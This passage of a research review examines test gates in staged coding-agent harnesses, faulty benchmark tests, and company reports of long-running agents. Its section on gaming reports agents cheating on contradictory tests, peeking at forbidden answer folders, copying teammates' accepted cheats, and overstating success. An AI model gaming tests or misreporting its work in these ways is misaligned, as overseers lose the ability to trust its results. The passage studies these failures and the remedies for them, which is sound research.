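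The figures for GPT-5.5 are consistent with this. When it started from correct code, its success rate rose from 61.2% on the first bug to 75.9% on the third. The later bugs may have been easier, but the agent also had more of the developers' work to learn from. Some of the 47.7-point gap at the third bug between starting from correct code and starting from the agent's own code therefore comes from that information, which a test gate would not supply. Peng and colleagues add that stages started separately may get more time and more retries in total than one continuous run, which would also widen the gap.

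The gap between correct code and the agent's own code therefore overstates what an agent would gain from a gate that only kept errors out. It also leaves out the benefit of retrying the current stage, which could be larger, judging by the ChainSWE arithmetic. A more direct measurement would keep the agent on its own code throughout and change only what it learns after each stage. FeatureArc's four levels are designed for that comparison. Running the same features at the third level, where the agent is told only whether the stage passed, and at the fourth, where it gets no feedback, would show how much of the fall from 62.7% to 28.5% pass-or-fail feedback could prevent. Wang and colleagues mention that Tencent, where most of them work, already tests its models at the first three levels, but the paper reports results only for the fourth.

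## Tests that are wrong, incomplete or gamed

Tests are often unreliable, but the chain benchmarks judge an agent's code by hidden tests, and most of the arithmetic so far assumes such tests are correct. A wrong test causes false rejections, as the 9,500-row minimum did in the housing job. An incomplete test causes false passes because it doesn't check the faulty part. An agent can also game a test by making it pass in a way the task forbids, without doing the work.

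### SciCode's reference answers

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from code that scientists use in their own research. It has 80 problems, split by hand into 338 subproblems, with a median of three per problem and a maximum of 15. For each subproblem, the model writes a function, and tests compare the function's output with that of a reference solution. A problem counts as solved only if every subproblem passes. In the most realistic setting, where models built on their own earlier code and got no background notes, the best model of 2024 passed 26.0% of the subproblems and solved 4.6% of the problems.

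Tian and colleagues checked the problems more carefully than most people would check a test gate. At least two scientists from the same field reviewed each question, its solution and its tests, and a scientist from another field checked that the question was clear. Then GPT-4 attempted the parts, and scientists studied its errors and rewrote tests that might pass wrong code.

By 2026 the strongest models all solved about 60% of the parts. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced much of this clustering to defects in the benchmark. They re-derived the answers to the 65 problems used for scoring and found 263 defects. Of these, 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions, while only eight made a test too lenient. Recognizing 150 of the 192 required a specialist in the relevant physics or mathematics. One reference solution had a sign error in a formula, and one test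 had a tolerance so tight that ordinary rounding differences failed correct programs. The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a reference answer that depended on a choice the question had not specified.

Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that had no unique answer and repaired everything else. They then ran twelve models on both versions. Here are five of the models.

| Model | Parts passed, original | Parts passed, repaired | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, repaired |
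|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

After the repairs, every model gained between 53 and 70 points on whole problems, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first place to sixth. Some of the gain comes from clearer questions rather than fairer tests, because many repairs added a missing detail to the question. The difference hardly matters for a gate, since an agent that can't know which convention the test requires will fail it whether the flaw is in the question or the test. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, and most scores come from a single run, but gains this large can't be noise.

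### Why a few bad tests sink most chains

If a fraction d of the gates reject everything, an agent that never makes a mistake finishes n stages with probability (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of gates that reject everything | 3 stages | 6 stages | 15 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 46% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 21% |

With 5% of its gates broken, a harness would stop even a perfect agent in more than half of its 15-stage jobs.

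SciCode's defect rate was far higher. Of its 287 scored parts, 155 (54%) had defects that could reject correct work. If these defects were spread at random, a three-part problem would have none about 10% of the time (0.46³), and in fact 6 of the 64 problems (9%) had none. The models still solved more problems than that, because many of the defects rejected only some correct solutions. A program passed if it happened to use the same convention as the reference answer.

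GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was 40 points lower on the original benchmark than on the repaired one for individual parts, and 69 points lower for whole problems. Cubing its pass rates on the parts predicts that it would solve about 20% of three-part problems on the original benchmark and 95% on the repaired one, close to the actual 23.4% and 92.2%.

Bad tests do more harm in a gated harness than in a benchmark like SciCode, where a model can go on to the next part after a failure. Switching to a stronger model doesn't help much, because the same bad tests limit every model's score. This is why SciCode's scores had stopped rising.

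### Tests that accept only one correct fix

SciCode's defects come from difficult science, but tests for ordinary software have similar ones. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out necessary information and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the issue reported that a library ignored one of its settings, but the test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

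These percentages are probably too high because three people labelled each task and OpenAI counted the most severe label. If each reviewer independently flagged 10% of sound tasks by mistake, at least one of the three would flag 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this overcounting to be more certain of the 500 tasks it kept.

Even this filter let many bad tests through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the description never mentions, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for.

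Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The best scores had reached about 80%, so bad tests could explain many of the remaining failures. Some passes could also reflect memory, because every leading model that OpenAI tested could recite the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice after its audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

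Developers write such tests to confirm one change they have already made. Anyone who writes gates after sketching a solution can do the same, and the gates will then reject agents that solve the problem another way.

### Code that passes its tests and fails in use

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a visible test suite can miss. Agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, from written specifications. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements, so a correct program would pass both. FeatureArc's check on the whole feature uses the same idea.

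Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score, whatever its hidden score was. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 points lower than its visible score. The gap tended to grow with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size only roughly predicts the gap (R² = 0.21). Weaker models had larger gaps.

When code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, the usual cause was that its parts didn't work together. One agent wrote a database with separate code for each kind of query. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces didn't share the information that a combined query needs. Agent K's setup tests can miss a similar problem by accepting images paired with the wrong labels.

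Adding tests for combinations to the visible suite had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on a C compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. Better tests help much more when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback than when it finds the work too hard.

Entire categories of behaviour can also go untested. The same paper examines a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and that passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. The compiler scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of rejecting. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nothing had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. A gate for the housing job should include a file that the program should reject.

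Some faults cannot be caught by any test of behaviour. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after an adjustment for how inconsistent such decisions are. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to review comments, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents could do with feedback.

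### How often agents game a test

A program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may be incomplete rather than written to game the tests, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. SpecBench labels the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", although its own case studies found few deliberate exploits. Measuring gaming requires a situation in which cheating is unmistakable.

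Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering existing tests so that they contradicted the task description. They told agents to follow the description, so every pass was a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repository tasks when they changed one expected value in each task's tests, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. On short contest problems with one changed value, it cheated on 2.9%.

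Newer models cheated more often on ImpossibleBench. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found that four 2026 models cheated on 78% to 100% of its tasks, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, which gives agents a chance to tamper with tests.

Roth and colleagues also built a test bed of 89 command-line tasks, leaving the answers where the agent could find them with a notice not to look. GPT-5.6 Sol looked in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and telling it to leave solutions and tests alone reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked in 47.7% of runs with no added instruction, 59.8% with the general one, and 16.3% when the instruction named the forbidden folder. These rates are minimums for cheating overall, since the monitoring caught only this kind.

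Opportunities to game tests are common in ordinary benchmarks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models were told to pass the checks on 1,860 tasks without doing the work. They succeeded on 22% of the tasks. That figure measures how weak the checks were, and an agent that isn't trying to cheat would exploit them less often.

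Gaming can make a measurement unreliable. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR was estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

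It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that ImpossibleBench found more cheating among stronger models, except for the Claude family, while SpecBench found smaller gaps. Rogero also cites an analysis of real coding sessions, nearly 2% of which contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success or weakening oversight of its work.

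Rates of test gaming range from 7 cases in 800 runs in TDFlow to 100% in ImpossibleBench, so no single rate belongs in the false-pass formula. The most important difference between these test beds is probably that honest work could pass TDFlow's sound tests but not ImpossibleBench's deliberately wrong ones. If so, a wrong test in a gated harness rejects every honest attempt and also rewards cheating, because the agent can't go on until something passes.

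### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens after one agent successfully cheats on a faulty test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

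In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. The team figure is from the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. Most gated harnesses include a very similar statement.

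Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully prevent copying. In one experiment, a second model reviewed the code and refused 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

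Agents may have treated the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. They may also have copied the cheat because the record gave them a working method. All correct programs failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat contained code that would pass. Both explanations may be true, since the label made a large difference but most agents copied the cheat even when the experimenters had labelled it rejected.

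Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the record had no labels, a chat message naming the faulty test cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

These results also matter for a single agent working in stages. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. In another experiment, agents started a second problem with an empty record, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again on the second, compared with 32% of the others. The gap mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A false pass at an early gate could therefore make an agent more likely to game later ones, and starting each stage with a new conversation might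 limit that.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the study doesn't show how often cheating would begin in practice. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### What the remedies achieve

Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help when they thought a task contained an error. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repository tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a small drop in ordinary performance. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on repository tasks. A report option is easy to build and gives a harness some protection against gates that no correct program can pass.

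**Independent authorship.** An agent that writes both the code and the test tends to make the same mistake in both, as the repair experiments showed. A separate author may not be enough, because SciCode's first reviewers looked over existing answers and missed errors that Hu and colleagues found by re-deriving the answers. A second person should therefore solve the stage without seeing the first solution, then run both solutions through the gate. If they disagree, the question or the test needs fixing. No experiment in this literature changes only the author of the tests, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

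**Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests brought successful cheating on ImpossibleBench close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost the feedback. Making the tests read-only kept the feedback and prevented some forms of cheating. A harness can provide feedback and still limit cheating by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another for the final decision. The second set matters more as the agent gets more attempts. On the contradictory repository tests, allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while success on the ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%. In SpecBench's compiler task, a harness that kept the program with the best visible score discarded a genuine compiler that scored 53% on visible tests and 43% on hidden ones. It chose a program that only reproduced the expected results and scored 97% on visible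 tests and 0% on hidden ones.

Hidden tests lose their value if the agent sees their results after every attempt, since it can then adjust its code until they pass. Vaid suggests that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but did not evaluate this.

**Re-running earlier tests.** SWE-bench already runs regression tests after each patch. The evidence for re-running earlier tests at every gate is indirect and comes mainly from SWE-Milestone, where damage to old behaviour built up over long runs. Re-running also means that a wrong test blocks every later stage instead of one, so a test should be shown to pass on correct work before it joins the permanent set.

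**Human review.** People find problems that models miss. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, while the review by agents and a researcher flagged 27.4%. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Models monitoring transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's short problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks.

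But people miss many errors too. SWE-bench Verified still had dozens of bad tests after three reviewers had checked each task, and SciCode had errors even though at least three scientists had worked on each problem. Reviewing everything also defeats the purpose of an automatic gate. Reviewers' time is probably best spent on gates that several independent attempts have failed in the same way, because that pattern often means the test is wrong, and on the finished program, where METR's maintainers found many problems that the tests had missed.

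## Reports from long-running coding systems

Companies that build coding agents also publish accounts of systems they have left running for hours, days or weeks. These jobs are larger than most in the experiments, and some failures appear only at that size. But nearly all the accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools involved, and most describe a single run judged by the system's builder. They are therefore good evidence that an outcome is possible, but not of how often it occurs.

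### A list of features marked as failing

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 worked over many sessions on a short request, such as building a copy of claude.ai. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, so the next session had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job finished.

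Anthropic's solution starts with an "initializer" agent that expands the request into a list of features, over 200 in this case, and marks every one as failing. Each entry has steps for checking it. For the button that starts a new chat, the steps are to click it, confirm that a new conversation opens, and confirm that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also writes a start-up script and a progress log. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, describe what each later session does:

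1. It reads the log, starts the application and runs a quick test that it still works.
2. It picks one feature that is still marked as failing.
3. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
4. If the feature works, it saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
5. It ends, and the next session starts with an empty context.

In this design, a failed feature doesn't block work on the others, but the run can't end until the whole list passes. Wang and Huang's harness for a small model also places its gate at the exit. The gate here is weak because the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. The team stored the list in JSON because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a plain text document, but the format doesn't prevent overwriting.

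Wilson says the long list could also force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions from the first session, much as the plans in Parsel and DecompRL sometimes did.

### A contract before each sprint

*Harness design for long-running application development*, which Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a system with three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator builds the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then tests the running application by clicking through it in a browser and checking its database.

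The planner leaves out most technical detail because a wrong detail in the specification would spread into everything built on it. The resulting specification is too loose to test the code against, so the generator and evaluator negotiate a "sprint contract" before any code is written. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator raises objections until they agree on what counts as done. In the main example, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for one part of the program.

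After each sprint, the evaluator grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its hard threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong. This setup has all four ingredients of a staged harness, and the evaluator, rather than the generator, decides whether a sprint passes.

The contract gives some protection against the shared mistakes seen in the repair experiments, because the tests come before the code and a second agent with its own prompt and context reviews them. But the generator still drafts the criteria, and both agents run on the same model, so they may misread the specification in the same way.

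### An evaluator that approved known bugs

The evaluator was unreliable in early runs. Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, dismiss them as minor and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious uses of a feature. Rajasekaran read its logs, found judgments that a human reviewer would have made differently, and changed the prompt. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

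These errors are false passes, whereas Im's GPT-5.6 Sol judge was far too strict. Since model judges can err in either direction, a designer has to measure a judge on work whose quality is already known.

Using a separate evaluator still made the problem easier. Agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and Rajasekaran found it far easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. Prabaker adds that the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's transcript but preferred not to, because the generator's reasoning can make the evaluator share its mistaken confidence. OpenAI also used a separate checker in a December 2025 demonstration, in which its Codex agent spent about 12 hours rewriting a software tool in another programming language, with a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. But the /goal command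 that OpenAI added to Codex in April 2026 keeps the agent working until the agent itself judges the objective complete or uses up its token budget, according to Noqta's *OpenAI's Codex CLI Adds /goal Command for Long-Horizon Autonomous Coding* (2026).

An earlier web design experiment by Rajasekaran shows that improvements credited to feedback can have other causes. The evaluator's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds of criticism. But the first version, written before any criticism, was already better than the model's output with no prompting, probably because the generator had read the grading criteria. Rajasekaran also regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so a harness like this should keep every version and choose among them.

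### A broken game and a working one

Rajasekaran compared the March harness with a single agent by giving both the same request, for a program for making and playing simple video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. According to *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked plausible, with editors for levels and characters, but in the games the characters didn't respond to the keyboard because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. The harness's planner had expanded the request to 16 features over ten sprints. The result was playable, though a character could overlap a platform after landing on it and one level had a wall too high to jump.

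Rajasekaran's preferences can't explain the finding about which game worked, because anyone could check that by pressing the arrow keys. They matter more for the claims about polish, because Rajasekaran had tuned the evaluator to agree with them. Slavin's objection to experimenters' own tests applies fairly strongly to those claims.

The bigger problem is that the comparison has only one run on each side. The single agent might usually produce a working game and have failed just this once. The budgets were also very unequal, since $200 would pay for 22 single-agent runs. If only one such run in ten produced a playable game, 22 runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one, although finding it would require testing the games.

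The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the gates, because the harness had a better specification, a separate evaluator, feedback and more compute. Rajasekaran doesn't report how many sprints failed or how many tries they needed, so we can't tell how often the hard thresholds changed anything. The evaluator did find specific faults, including one in how the server matched web addresses that, according to Prabaker, passed the unit tests but could have broken the program in use.

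Prabaker calls the harness an expensive experiment rather than an efficient way to build an application, and says its scores don't compare well across products and runs. Wilson says the full design mainly suits new projects, unless a team does a lot of testing and customizing for its own codebase.

### Taking the sprints out

Rajasekaran next tried to make the harness cheaper. The first attempt cut it back radically, but the results got worse, and so much had changed at once that it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then did an informal ablation, removing one part at a time.

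Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work. The model could work for longer and was better at finding its own mistakes, so Rajasekaran removed the sprints. The evaluator now checked the application only after the generator had finished building it. Rajasekaran tested this setup by requesting a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without anyone dividing the job for it.

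The other two agents were still useful. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and built a program with fewer features. In the first round of checks, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, although the specification asked for it. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The evaluator couldn't hear, however, so it was little help in improving the music, which Prabaker and Wilson describe as poor.

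Checking late did much less harm than we would expect from the six-stage arithmetic, because the generator repaired the finished program instead of starting again. This works only if early mistakes stay easy to fix, and in the chain benchmarks they often did not.

The model, the harness and the requested program all changed between the game maker and the music program, so this run doesn't show that the sprints had become useless. A direct test would have been to run Opus 4.6 on the music program with and without sprints, preferably several times each.

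### Weaknesses that disappear and tasks that get harder

One reading of this history is that staging makes up for a model's weaknesses and becomes useless once the model no longer has them. The clearest example is a different part of Anthropic's harness, its context resets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached its context limit, so the harness regularly cleared the context and started a new session from notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this and that the resets had become "dead weight", though Prabaker's talk places the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The shrinking gap between SWE-agent and OpenHands on newer Claude models also fits this reading.

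Rajasekaran instead thinks that support remains useful as models improve, but for harder tasks. With Opus 4.5, the test applications were at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. With Opus 4.6, the generator could do much of the same work alone, and the evaluator added only overhead there, but it still helped with the parts at the limit of the generator's ability.

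Whether gates are still useful with a newer model depends on whether its jobs have also become longer. A new model that gets each stage right 97% of the time completes the six-stage task 83% of the time without gates. On a job with 30 such stages, it succeeds only 40% of the time, and gates are worth having again.

The second reading is hard to refute, because there is always a harder task to try. Testing it would require running several generations of models on a fixed set of tasks, from easy to very hard, with and without each part of the harness. None of these builders did that. The chain benchmarks suggest that plenty of hard tasks remain.

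The four ingredients may also lose their usefulness at different rates. Rajasekaran describes removing the task splitting first and keeping the checking. This would make sense if sprints mainly helped the model stay coherent over a long session, while the evaluator caught the generator's overconfidence about its own work.

### Builders who loosened their gates

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, worked for close to a week on a web browser. Planner agents created tasks and worker agents carried them out. At one time, all the work passed through an "integrator" agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Cursor removed this gate after hundreds of workers ended up queuing for it.

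A month later, Lin reported in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when the system required completely correct code before every commit (a saved change to the shared code), one typo could stop every worker. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, and many overwrote each other's repairs. Cursor dropped the requirement and let errors stand until an agent fixed them. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figure, and recommends a final clean-up pass before any release.

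This result makes sense when many agents share one codebase. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of having an unfixed error in the shared code at any moment, the code is entirely clean only 37% of the time, and requiring it to be clean would stop every agent the other 63% of the time. A gate between the stages of one agent's job stops only that agent. Lin's experience is therefore a good reason not to make many agents wait for one another, but a weaker reason to drop gates inside a single chain of work. The browser was also a research project that Cursor expected to have faults and didn't intend for outside use.

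*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a similar choice at OpenAI. A team that grew from three engineers to seven used Codex to write an internal product of about a million lines in five months, with no code written by hand. The team kept "minimal blocking merge gates" because agents produced changes much faster than people could review them and mistakes were easy to fix. Lopopolo says the same policy would be irresponsible where changes come slowly.

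OpenAI's team merged code loosely but automatically enforced strict rules about structure, such as which parts of the program may depend on which. The error messages from these checks put instructions for fixing the problem straight into the agent's context. Loose merging also let in poor code, which the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up until it set up background agents to do this continuously. Any comparison of working with and without gates has to include this cleanup work.

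### Programs with a known right answer

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes adding gates late in a project. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that could build a working Linux kernel. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. No planner divided the work. Each agent chose the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small file that the others could see.

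Since the tests were the only guide, Carlini says they had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check to keep new commits from breaking working code. This rule is narrower than Cursor's because it doesn't make an agent responsible for errors that were already there, though it could still slow a larger group.

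The Linux kernel caused the most trouble because building it was one large test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini left the task whole but split the test, using a harness that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had built. Agents could then work on different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler built both, so the agents also had to look for those pairs.

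Carlini had a reference that most projects lack, as did other large agent-built projects. The tool in OpenAI's 12-hour demonstration already existed in another language, and so did Bun, a program for running JavaScript. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of an early Claude Fable 5 did most of Bun's rewrite, producing over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. In a rewrite, the old program can settle most questions about what the new one should do. These projects are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would handle a job whose requirements are still unclear, as they usually are for a new business application.

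Carlini's compiler still had limits despite good tests. It used GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Attempts to fix the remaining faults often broke something else. Carlini also worried that people too easily see tests pass and assume the job is done.

### A comparison with hidden tests

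Cursor's next experiment provides the strongest evidence from any builder. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin compared an old and a new version of Cursor's system on the same job, with the same models and the same amount of time. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without its source code or the internet. Lin graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents did not know about this test.

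Each version ran with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new version's databases answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and the old version's between 11% and 77%. All four runs of the new version later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old version eventually reached 100% too, but the core of its database had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new version.

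The new version had several changes that bear on staging:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and have to ensure that no two parts of the job decide the same question.
- Several reviewing agents check the work, and each sees something different: the worker's whole transcript, only its output, or only the codebase.
- When a worker reports that a file has grown too large, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up.
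- Agents may deliberately break shared code outside their own task if they leave a comment that explains why. Other agents' code then fails to compile, and they find the comment and adapt.

Lin suspects that the stacked reviews contributed a lot. They fit the earlier point that a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. But Cursor changed all of this at once, along with the software that stores and merges the code, so the experiment can't show how much the reviews or the better splitting contributed. Each combination of models also ran only once per version, though the new version did better in all four comparisons.

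The choice of planner and worker models had a large effect on cost. Using GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, and both setups reached 100%. Liu and colleagues found that a bigger model helped more with carrying out a plan than with making it. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues' small models were much weaker than their large ones, whereas The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 scores close to GPT-5.5 on benchmarks and differs mainly in price.

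Lin had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5. With the same prompts, its runs spiralled out of control, unlike any other model's, apparently because it took emphatic wording more literally. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. A harness can therefore become outdated even when the new model still needs it, because its instructions were suited to how the old model behaves.

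A much smaller project shows what the hidden test added. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* describes a database of about 19,000 lines that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote together. It passed all 282 unit tests the agents had written. Its creator was certain it would fail SQLite's official tests and didn't run them. One reader soon found that joining NULL to "hello" produced "NULLhello", where SQLite returns NULL.
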